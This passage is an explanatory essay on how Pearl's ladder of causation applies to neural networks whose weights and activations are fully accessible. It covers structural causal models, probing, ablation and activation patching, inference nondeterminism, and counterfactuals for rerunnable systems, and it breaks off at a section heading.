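# Pearl's ladder of causation applied to fully observable neural networks

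## Pearl's three rungs, and a neural network written as a causal model

The ladder of causation, proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, ranks questions about cause and effect on three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers what one observation indicates about another. The middle rung, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes something. The top rung, counterfactuals, covers how a particular case would have turned out if one thing about it had been different. In medicine or economics, the rungs call for different evidence because investigators see only part of the system they study and cannot rerun the same case. With an artificial neural network, anyone who has the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output) can record every intermediate value, then rerun the same input with one of those values changed and see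 what comes out. It is unclear whether the three rungs remain distinct for such a system and, if they don't, what their order would reflect.

Aspirin and a headache can illustrate all three rungs; *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) uses them for the upper two. Let X be whether a person takes aspirin and Y whether the headache is gone an hour later. The rung of association concerns how often the headache goes away among people who happened to take aspirin. This is P(y | x), the probability that Y = y among cases in which X = x. The rung of intervention concerns how often the headache would go away if everybody were made to take aspirin. This is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means setting X to x from outside, whatever the person would otherwise have done. The two probabilities can differ, since people who choose to take aspirin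 may have worse headaches than people who do not. The rung of counterfactuals concerns how something that has already happened could have gone differently. For example, if a woman took aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Pearl writes such quantities as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. For a single case u, with every circumstance settled, the probability is replaced by a definite value, Y_x(u), which is the value Y would have taken in case u had X been x.

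According to Pearl, answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. A shop's sales records do not show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. A controlled experiment could show this. But no experiment can show how the people who received a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from the same people. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal models, data from a lower rung leave questions on the higher rungs unanswered.

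### Structural causal models

All three rungs get their exact meaning from one mathematical object, the structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, it has four parts:

- U, the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model and which the model does not explain;
- V, the endogenous variables, whose values the model computes;
- F, a function for each endogenous variable, v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes within V and u_i for its outside inputs;
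- P(U), a probability for every setting of the exogenous variables.

The arrow in the third item denotes an assignment, not an equation that can be solved in either direction. A complete setting u of the exogenous variables is a unit, such as one patient with all of that patient's relevant characteristics. As long as no variable indirectly causes itself, u determines the value of every other variable. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(U) unchanged. Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in this altered model for unit u.

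With that in hand, each rung is a way of adding up probabilities over units:

- Association: P(y) is the sum of P(u) over units with Y(u) = y.
- Intervention: P(y | do(x)) is the sum of P(u) over units with Y_x(u) = y.
- Counterfactual: P(y_x, x′, y′) is the sum of P(u) over units with Y_x(u) = y and also X(u) = x′ and Y(u) = y′.

Dividing the last sum by P(x′, y′) gives the counterfactual probability, the only one of the three that depends on how the same unit behaves under both the original model and the altered one.

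A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients have an unobserved natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all resistant patients have hypertension, and no other patients do. Physicians prescribe a drug to 90 per cent of patients with hypertension and 10 per cent of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated patients, so the drug looks very effective. But 25 per cent would survive if everybody took it, and 40 per cent if nobody did. The records are misleading because the physicians unknowingly prescribed the drug mostly to resistant patients.

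Would the drug have saved an untreated patient who died? Pearl answers such questions in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances from what happened. Before anything is known about the patient, the chance of resistance is 25 per cent. The patient was not prescribed the drug, which makes hypertension, and therefore resistance, unlikely. The death lowers the chance of resistance further, to about 2 per cent. Action replaces the prescription function with "treated". Prediction recomputes the outcome with the inferred circumstances held fixed. Treated patients live if and only if they are resistant, so the chance that the drug would have saved this patient is about 2 per cent. Treating everybody gave a survival rate of 25 per cent, and the difference comes entirely from the abduction step.

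*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives a starker example. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, and a single fair coin decides both, so either the room has oxygen and someone strikes a match, or neither happens. An experimenter who forces a match to be struck gets a fire half the time. But whenever there was no match and no fire, there was also no oxygen, so the probability that striking a match would have started a fire is zero. Repeating the experiment would only confirm the one-half. To work out the zero, one has to know the function that determines whether there is a fire, and how the hidden factors vary together.

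### What a network learns, and what can be learned about it

The ladder became widely known among people who work on neural networks through Pearl's criticism of machine learning. In January 2018 he argued that machine learning operated almost entirely in a statistical mode, and he put deep learning on the rung of association, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". He held that a better training objective would not help as long as the system optimised some property of the observed data and made no reference to the world beyond them. That May, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote in a newspaper that learning programs could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way around. Quanta Magazine's interview from the same week, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), states the remedy in its title. Bareinboim and colleagues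 draw the line a little differently, listing supervised and unsupervised learning under association but placing reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards, under intervention.

That debate is about what a network can learn about causes in the world. Full access to the weights bears on a separate question, which is what an investigator can learn about causes inside the network. Suppose someone trains a network on the hospital records above, with the prescription as its only input. If training goes well, the network will predict survival at 0.74 for treated patients and 0.32 for untreated ones. An investigator who switches the input from "untreated" to "treated" sees the prediction rise by 0.42. This experiment leaves no doubt that the network's input has a causal effect on its output. But the rise would mislead anyone deciding whether to prescribe the drug, which lowers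 survival by 15 percentage points. Pearl's complaint could be entirely right about this network without weakening the investigator's causal knowledge of it. A network with a perfect grasp of pharmacology would be no easier or harder to intervene on.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of language models, makes the same distinction at the outset. It treats a network's internal structure as a causal model, but explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally.

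### The network as a causal model

A feedforward network computes in layers, each a fixed function of earlier ones, with no loops. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the hidden layers and Y is the output. Read as a structural causal model, this has one exogenous variable, the input X. The endogenous variables are H1, H2 and Y, and the layers f1, f2 and f3 supply the functions. Nothing inside the network is random. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, so is every value that follows. A unit, which in the hospital was a patient with an unobserved constitution, is now an image or a prompt, and the investigator has it on file.

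*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) already contained a short proof that any feedforward network is equivalent to a structural causal model, because each neuron is a function of the neurons in the layer before. A corollary removes the hidden layers by substituting each layer's functions into the next, until the outputs depend directly on the inputs. The proof assumes that independent noise variables feed the input neurons, which is awkward for images or text, where neighbouring pixels and words depend heavily on one another. The assumption is unnecessary, because the general definition allows exogenous variables to depend on each other in any way, and Asiaee's version avoids it by treating the whole input as one variable.

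Large language models fit the same scheme. McGrath and colleagues write a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a causal model in which the prompt is exogenous and every internal value and output is endogenous. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, and arrows between words run only from earlier words to later ones. Networks that use randomness, such as diffusion models for images, need an additional exogenous variable for each source of noise.

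An intervention means the same thing in a neural network as in Pearl's framework. To perform do(h = v), the investigator runs the network, replaces the value of h with v when the computation reaches it, and lets the remaining layers finish. McGrath and colleagues remark that their position is almost the reverse of ordinary causal research. They know the causal model with complete certainty, can read all its variables at once and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, but the variables have no obvious meaning. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, had already conceded that a network's own structure and weights are a technically correct causal representation of it but a poor explanation, because a person wants to know whether detecting a head led the network to report a pedestrian, and no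 single neuron stands for a head.

The weights fix the functions, but they leave one of the four parts undetermined, P(U), which is the probability of each possible input. Asiaee requires the investigator to declare it as the input distribution over which a claim is meant to hold. Claims about what usually accompanies an activation, or what an intervention does on average, need this distribution, but a claim about one prompt does not.

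### Probes, ablations and patches

Interpretability research, which studies the inside of neural networks, has a few standard procedures, all of which work with activations. An activation is a number or vector of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's recorded activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that predicts whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative from a language model's layer 12 activations, with 92 per cent accuracy. The paper places probing on the rung of association because the investigator only observes ordinary runs. The accuracy shows that a classifier can extract sentiment from layer 12, but the network itself may not use that information.

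Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, an average or some other fixed value. It belongs to the rung of intervention and measures the total effect of the change, including how later layers respond. That response can be large. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) in a language model with 7 billion parameters. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and other layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the score that the leading answer had lost. A weak effect under ablation therefore doesn't prove that the component did little in the intact run.

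Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the value recorded in another, then completes the computation. Typically the investigator has a "clean" prompt that the network completes correctly and a "corrupted" variant on which it fails, and copies one clean activation into the corrupted run. If g is a score for the correct answer, Asiaee measures the recovery as

(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

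cut off at 0 and 1, so that 0 means the patch recovered nothing and 1 that it recovered the clean behaviour in full. Patching too usually counts as intervention, though writers differ on how much it proves. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, contrasts it with probing on the ground that it permits "definitive causal claims" (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls it causal tracing). Joshi and colleagues allow only that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. The cautious wording seems the better one. A successful patch establishes that the copied activation made a difference in those runs, and leaves open whether other components could have produced the same answer.

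Joshi and colleagues reserve the top rung for questions about one observed run. For example, if a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one such question is what it would have produced in that same run if the activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In the notation above, this is Y_h=v(x), where x is the Eiffel Tower prompt and v is the value from the Colosseum run. The question describes the same overwriting operation as a patch, but in their view an ordinary patching experiment does not by itself answer it.

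### A two-bit network

Real networks are too large to check by hand, and a very small one is enough for most of the logic. It has two input bits, x1 and x2, and two hidden units that copy them:

a ← x1, b ← x2

The network has two versions, which differ in how they compute the output Y. In the copy network, Y ← a, and b has no influence on the output. In the XOR network, Y ← a XOR b, where XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1.

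| x1 | x2 | a | b | Copy network: Y = a | XOR network: Y = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary feedforward network can compute XOR. Such networks commonly use the ReLU function r(t), which equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1) gives the last column. The two extra units that compute the r terms can stay inside the function for Y.

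As a causal model, either version has exogenous variables x1 and x2 and endogenous variables a, b and Y. Because b is a separate variable from x2, do(b = 1) replaces the function that copies x2 into b and leaves x2 unchanged. The table lists all four possible inputs, but the definition does not include P(x1, x2), which determines how often each input occurs, if at all.

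## What has to be hidden for the rungs to separate

Lower-rung data leave higher-rung questions open only for someone who does not already know how the system works. Informal accounts of the ladder often omit this condition, but Bareinboim and colleagues include it explicitly in the full statement of their causal hierarchy theorem.

The theorem concerns a finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and all the structural causal models that have exactly those observed variables. The models can differ in their functions, their hidden variables and the probabilities of the hidden variables' values. The only restriction is that no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. One of the models, M*, is the true one. Two models agree on a rung if they assign the same value to every probability on that rung. A higher rung *collapses* to a lower one, relative to M*, if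 every model that agrees with M* on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher rung. An investigator with complete lower-rung data could then use any model that fits the data to answer every higher-rung question correctly, even if the model is wrong about how the system works.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the models for which any rung collapses form a set of measure zero. To define the measure, they group models that agree on all counterfactuals and represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in that space, much as a line takes up no area, so the chance of drawing such a model at random from any smooth distribution is zero. The result concerns an investigator who has unlimited data but knows neither the functions nor the probabilities of the hidden variables.

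The result is stronger for the lower step of the ladder, because intervention never collapses to association, whereas counterfactuals do collapse to intervention in some models. If X affects Y, for instance, there is always a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets both of them directly. The rival yields the same observational data, but changing X in it does nothing to Y. In one example of the upper step collapsing, from the same paper, a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X. When experiments force X to 0 or 1, Y always takes that value, so no hidden circumstance can be altering how Y responds, and the experimental results determine every counterfactual.

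*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a companion result that does not rely on volume. The cases in which experiments determine all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, roughly one so full of holes that it contains no complete region, however small. The paper connects this result to statistical verifiability. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests would converge on it when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. No assumption strong enough to support counterfactual conclusions in general is verifiable in this sense, even with unlimited experiments.

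### A hidden cause with four values

A small example from Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows what the hidden variables do. X is one of two prompts and Y is one of two answers, both coded as 0 or 1. All anyone knows is how often each prompt gets the answer 1. Let p be P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and q be P(Y = 1 | X = 0). A hidden cause U, independent of the prompt, takes one of four values, which cover every way in which Y could respond to X. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, two of the models that fit are:

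| U | How Y responds | Y if X = 1 | Y if X = 0 | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | copies X | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | reverses X | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

In both models, Y is 1 in 30 per cent of cases with X = 1 and in 50 per cent of cases with X = 0. Experiments cannot tell the models apart either, because U does not influence which prompt occurs, so forcing X gives the same percentages as observing it. The models differ on whether, in a case where X and Y were both 1, Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. In model A, only U = 0 fits such a case, and Y then copies X, so the probability that Y would have been 0 is 1. In model B, only U = 3 fits, and Y is then 1 whatever X is, so the probability is 0.

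Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical version with p = q = 0.5. The recovery rate is 50% with or without the treatment, so a randomised trial finds no effect. The treatment may do nothing to anybody, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. If a treated patient has died, the probability that the patient would have lived without the treatment is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

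Models A and B are the two ends of a continuous family. Let t be the probability that U = 3. To match the data, the other probabilities must then be

P(U = 0) = p − t, P(U = 1) = q − t, P(U = 2) = 1 − p − q + t

and the counterfactual probability in question is (p − t)/p, or 1 − t/p. None of the four probabilities can be negative. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this allows any t from 0 to 0.3, and so any answer from 0 to 1. But the more predictable Y is for a given X, the less freedom t has. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, t cannot exceed 0.01, so the answer lies between about 0.99 and 1. With p = 1 and q = 0, t has to be 0 and the answer is exactly 1. A hidden cause therefore separates experiments from counterfactuals only to the extent that it still affects Y once X is fixed.

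Pearl's framework attributes all randomness to hidden causes. Beckers quotes a 2009 book in which Pearl describes randomness as "owing merely to our ignorance of the underlying boundary conditions". On this view, U is an unrecorded fact about the case, and once somebody records it, the counterfactual has a definite answer. The boundary conditions of a patient's illness include much unrecorded biology, while those of a feedforward network running on its own are just the input, which the investigator chose.

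### An exception to the theorem, or outside its question

A network with known weights might be one of the rare models for which the rungs collapse, or the theorem might not apply to it at all. Which is right depends on what information the investigator has.

The theorem does not apply to someone who uses the weights. Whether the rungs collapse depends on how many rival models fit the same data, and someone who has the functions does not need to consider rivals. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as may be feasible in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, they can compute or simulate any causal quantity they like. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) describes acquiring that information as the main challenge of the field, since the rest is ordinary probabilistic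 reasoning.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, call a quantity identifiable if all models that satisfy the stated assumptions agree on it. They prove that suitable assumptions about the form of the functions can make every counterfactual identifiable at once. Knowing a network's weights is the strongest such assumption, because only one set of functions satisfies it.

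Suppose instead that the investigator cannot read the weights but can rerun the network and overwrite its activations. This investigator has only experimental data, so the theorem does apply, but the network is one of its exceptions. Ibeling and Icard point out that counterfactuals collapse to interventions in any fully deterministic model with finitely many variables, and a network running on a given input is fully deterministic. Such models have measure zero in the space of all causal models, but they exist in large numbers because engineers build networks from layers that compute fixed functions rather than drawing them at random from that space.

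Their result about verification still matters here. An investigator who reran a network a million times would very probably get the same output every time, even if a hidden cause changed the output once in a billion runs. The reruns can justify narrow bounds, as in the example with p = 0.99, but they can't establish that the network is exactly deterministic. People are confident of its determinism because they know how the software and the chips work.

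An investigator who has only recordings is in the same position as any other scientist with observational data. In the copy network from the two-bit example, Y depends on x1 only through a. A different network could compute Y directly from x1, ignoring a, and produce identical recordings on all four inputs. But setting a to 0 while x1 is 1 would change the output of the copy network and not the other.

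| Access | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Settled for the recorded inputs | Open | Open |
| Reruns with edits | Settled for the inputs run | Settled for the edits tried | Settled for the same inputs and edits, provided nothing hidden affects the result |
| Known equations | Settled once somebody specifies the input distribution | Settled for any given input and edit | Settled for any given input and edit |

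Knowing the equations partly reverses the usual order of difficulty. In the XOR network, the equations alone imply that setting b to 1 on the input (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. But they don't determine how often the output is 1 in ordinary use, which is a question on the lowest rung. The consequences of known equations also still have to be worked out. With billions of weights, the practical way to find out what an edit does is usually to run the network, so investigators with full access still spend much of their time doing experiments.

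### Random sampling and recorded seeds

The table assumes that the input determines everything else. In practice, several other things influence a language model's output, starting with the random choice of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate procedure called the sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the prompt in principle determines the whole text. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can lead to different texts.

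Even then, almost no computer does anything truly random. In one standard method that Beckers describes, a formula computes a number u between 0 and 1 from a starting value called the seed, which may be as arbitrary as the time of day. The sampler goes through all the tokens in a fixed order, adding up their probabilities, and picks the first token that brings the total above u. In a causal model of this process, the next token is a function of the preceding text and u, so u plays the same role as the hidden cause U.

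The earlier numbers show how much can depend on the sampler. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.3 when X = 1 and 0.5 when X = 0, and "yes" comes before "no" in the list. If u is below 0.3, both prompts get a "yes". Between 0.3 and 0.5, only X = 0 does, and above 0.5 neither does. These are the proportions of model B, so a run that said "yes" to X = 1 would also have said "yes" to X = 0. An odd sampler might go through the list backwards for X = 0 only. It would give each answer exactly as often, but its proportions would be those of model A, so a run that said "yes" to X = 1 would have said "no" to X = 0. Counting answers can't reveal which sampler was used, but reading the sampler's code can, and someone who also had a record of u could work out what any particular run would have said to the other prompt.

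Language models do not keep such a record by default. Beckers describes how Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the sampler in 2025 with one that does. They also designed it to keep the counterfactual text close to the original where possible, which is useful for some purposes but does not follow from the output probabilities.

Beckers doubts that anyone should want answers that depend on the seed. If the seed is the time of execution, what a model would have said to a different prompt may change completely between Tuesday and Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the question. Beckers prefers to treat each choice of token as truly random, and proves that the rungs then coincide for questions about changed prompts. This seems right for studying how a model tends to respond. It is less convincing for someone investigating one harmful answer, who may want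 to know whether a different instruction would have prevented it on that occasion. The seed is then one of the circumstances, and an investigator who runs the model can log it.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampler's randomness but does not always make a model repeatable. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

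In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that answers vary at temperature 0 mainly because servers process requests from many users together, in batches of varying size. The routines that add up long lists of numbers divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch, so each user's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. A common explanation had been that the many parallel cores of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but a server given exactly the same set of requests performs the same additions in the same order every time.

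In the notation of causal models, an activation is h ← f(x, b), where x is the prompt and b is the batch size. The function f is still deterministic, but users cannot observe b. To measure the consequences, He asked a language model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, and 992 of the 1,000 responses said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" while the other 8 said "New York City". When He replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, and 42 after some improvement.

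Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how rounding affects activations. In the two larger of three language models, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1 per cent in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. Across the three models, the first generated token changed for 2.1 per cent of the texts, and by the twentieth token the outputs differed for a quarter of them. In float32, a more precise format, none of the 5,610 texts tested per model diverged. Rounding alone rarely changed the probes' classifications. Only 0.076 per cent changed at the end of the prompt. During generation, 12.9 per cent changed where the two runs had produced different tokens, and no more than 0.15 per cent where the tokens matched. Rounding therefore matters mostly when it changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, because the network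 then processes a different text.

An investigator who ablates a component and compares the result with an earlier run in a different batch may therefore mistake a rounding difference for an effect of the ablation. Running the edited and unedited versions under identical conditions, including the same hardware, avoids the problem. Khatri's evidence suggests that higher precision also avoids it in most cases. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the chips can change a model's responses. According to *DiFR* (2025), even batch-invariant routines give exact reruns only if the model, software and device all stay the same.

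Within two weeks, the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, had built He's approach into their software, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. A similar program, vLLM, adopted it too. But the approach is still slow. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's output by 56 per cent, to about 415 tokens per second. That may be why companies mostly reserved the method for debugging and verification. By August 2026, according to *CoRun* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek was using deterministic execution for its V4 model to help with debugging and to make the later stages of training reproducible. Researchers had also found methods that needed less computation, including one that checks a token only when the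 leading candidates are close enough for rounding to change the choice.

### Closed models, tools and web pages

The company that runs a model can log the seed and the batch size, and can hold both fixed if it accepts the cost, but its customers usually can't. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. The outputs still diverged occasionally, at a small number of positions in the text. A customer of a closed model can choose the prompt and count the answers, which is enough to estimate the average effect of changing the prompt. If the answers to each prompt rarely vary, the bounds on the counterfactuals will also be narrow. But the activations are all hidden, so the customer can't overwrite them or answer even bottom-rung questions about them.

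Published weights do not entirely solve this. The same paper notes that providers offering the same open model have delivered different levels of performance, which is consistent with differences in how they format prompts, how far they compress the weights and which software they use. Unless a provider discloses the rest of its set-up, anyone who downloads the weights to explain one of its answers is studying a slightly different system.

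Tools are harder to deal with than seeds or rounding. Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run programs and send messages, and the results become part of their input. Suppose an agent looks up a flight, sees a price of 310 dollars and books a seat. A week later, an investigator wants to know whether the agent would have booked if one of its activations had been different. The price has since changed, so running the agent again would test a different case. If the log contains the page the agent read, the investigator can supply the old page and rerun everything up to the booking.

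This works only as long as the edited run makes the same requests as the original. If the edit leads the agent to look up trains instead, the log contains no timetable for that day, and knowing every weight doesn't help reconstruct one. Running the agent in a simulated environment from the start, with every page and program saved, would give any request a repeatable answer. But if the agent has already acted on the open internet, what the railway's website would have shown that day is a counterfactual about the world outside the network. The investigator has to infer it from incomplete evidence, like the doctor whose untreated patient has died.

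## Counterfactuals when the same input can be run again

The effect of a treatment t on a unit u, compared with a control c, is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), and nobody can observe both terms for the same unit. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a pupil spends fourth grade on either a new arithmetic course or the usual one, so we can observe only one of the two test scores.

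Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical way is to give t to some units and c to others, and estimate the average effect over the population instead of the effect on any one unit. The other way, common in laboratories and everyday life, is to expose the same unit to c and then to t. This requires assuming that the response does not depend on when the test is done and that the first exposure has no lasting effect. People make both assumptions when they try a light switch, though the test would prove little if the light had already been flickering by itself. Holland regarded such assumptions as untestable but often reasonable.

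The assumptions hold by construction for a feedforward network with fixed weights, because the functions are the same in every run and no run affects the next. Brady Neal makes the general point about computer programs in a blog post, *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*. A programmer can observe both outcomes by changing the line that sets the treatment and running the program again. One of Neal's examples is a network's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Someone who trains the network twice, changing only the learning rate, can subtract one test error from the other to get the effect on that particular network. Being able to observe both outcomes removes the usual reason for separating the upper two rungs of the ladder.

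### The argument for collapse

Suppose an investigator has run a network on input x and recorded an activation h and the output Y. What would the output have been in that very run if h had been v? The argument that an edited rerun gives the answer has four premises:

1. The input is the only thing that enters the network from outside, and the investigator has it on file. In Asiaee's model, x and the edit together determine every activation and the output.
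2. Abduction therefore has nothing to infer. In the hospital example, it had to estimate the patient's resistance. Here the investigator is already certain of x, and nothing else about the run can change that.
3. The edited run concerns the same unit. Both runs have the same setting of the exogenous variables.
4. Y_h=v(x) is by definition the value of Y for unit x after the constant v has replaced the function for h, and this is what the edited run computes.

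So the output of the edited run is the counterfactual. If h′ and y′ are the values from the original run,

P(Y_h=v = y | X = x, h = h′, Y = y′) = P(Y = y | do(h = v), X = x)

and both sides are either 0 or 1. The values h′ and y′ drop out on the right because x already implied them.

Two runs that differ only in when they happen count as the same unit in the model, because time is not an input to any of the network's functions. This holds even though, as Beckers acknowledges, nobody can turn back time and change what a user asked on a particular occasion. If something else affects the result, such as the chip, the batch size or the sampler's seed, it is an exogenous variable, and the argument fails until the investigator records it and holds it fixed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the input is the only outside influence, which is an empirical claim about the whole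 set-up.

### Mechanisms that work only once

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out exactly which distributions on the top rung an experimenter can sample from when no case can be repeated. They call a distribution realizable if some series of physical actions produces samples from it. Their central assumption is that a unit can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. For example, even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second trial would in effect involve a different patient.

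Some counterfactuals can still be measured under this assumption. An experimenter may be able to find out what a person was about to choose and then assign something else at random, which shows how people inclined towards x′ fare under x. Experimenters can also sometimes present different versions of the same cause to different mechanisms. To find out whether a distribution is realizable, one lists its variables together with everything that influences them under the stated conditions. An experimenter with the greatest possible powers can sample the distribution if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different conditions.

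Holland's problem is a special case, because the joint distribution of Y_x and Y_x′ contains Y twice. The distribution needed to tell whether the drug would have saved an untreated patient who died also contains Y twice. In a follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) determined which other counterfactuals can be calculated from the realizable ones. They describe the boundary of this set as a fundamental limit on exact causal inference without assumptions about the form of the functions, and they give bounds for some of the quantities outside it.

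The theorem does not limit an investigator with a neural network, because its central assumption is false there. The function for Y is arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it on the same input with h = v and then with h = v′. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) notes that a counterfactual can be well defined mathematically and still be unavailable to an experimenter, so it states the required experimental capabilities explicitly. The same definition of a counterfactual applies to the patient and the network, but an experimenter can rerun only the network under the same conditions.

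### Averages that hide an effect

The two-bit network shows what reruns add to averages. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each equal to 1 half of the time. In the XOR network, setting b to 0 makes the output equal to x1, and setting b to 1 makes it equal to 1 − x1. So

P(Y = 1 | do(b = 0)) = P(x1 = 1) = 0.5
P(Y = 1 | do(b = 1)) = P(x1 = 0) = 0.5

and the average effect of b is zero. It is also zero in the copy network, where b has no influence at all. The individual runs look quite different:

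| x1 | x2 | XOR network, b = 0 | XOR network, b = 1 | Copy network, b = 0 | Copy network, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Flipping b changes the XOR network's output on every input, and eight runs are enough to show this. In the earlier drug trial, equal recovery rates could likewise hide individual benefits and harms that cancelled out, but no trial could reveal them.

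*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses this difference to separate the upper two rungs. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment taken separately, and counterfactual if it depends on the joint distribution of outcomes under different treatments or on a single individual. Randomised trials reveal only the separate distributions. The paper places the benefit rate and the harm rate, the shares of units for which a treatment raises or lowers the outcome, on the top rung. In the XOR network, setting b to 1 rather than 0 raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, so both rates are 0.5. In the copy network both are 0. The average effect is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, so it is 0 in both networks and cannot distinguish them.

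Asiaee treats the state of a network after a given input and edit as a list of values, which becomes a probability distribution only when somebody draws the inputs or edits at random. The average effect of an ablation over a thousand prompts is therefore the mean of a thousand differences, each a unit-level effect of the kind Holland thought unobservable. An investigator who reports only the average has usually had these individual results already. Holland also warned that if effects vary widely, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. Medical researchers cannot avoid this problem, but interpretability researchers can report the individual effects along with the average.

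A simulation by Raghavan and Bareinboim shows that the loss can matter in practice. A college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for a scholarship. It wants applicants who passed the first screening and failed the second to be ones who would still have failed the second if they had been of another race. When the college trained its models to satisfy fairness measures based only on interventions, nearly half of 1,000 simulated classifiers missed the counterfactual target by more than 5 percentage points. When it trained them on the counterfactual measure itself, nearly all met the requirement. The college could calculate that measure by sending the same CV to the two models under different names. Because the models are programs, it could also run a CV through one model twice, which the once-only assumption rules out.

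### Effects along one route

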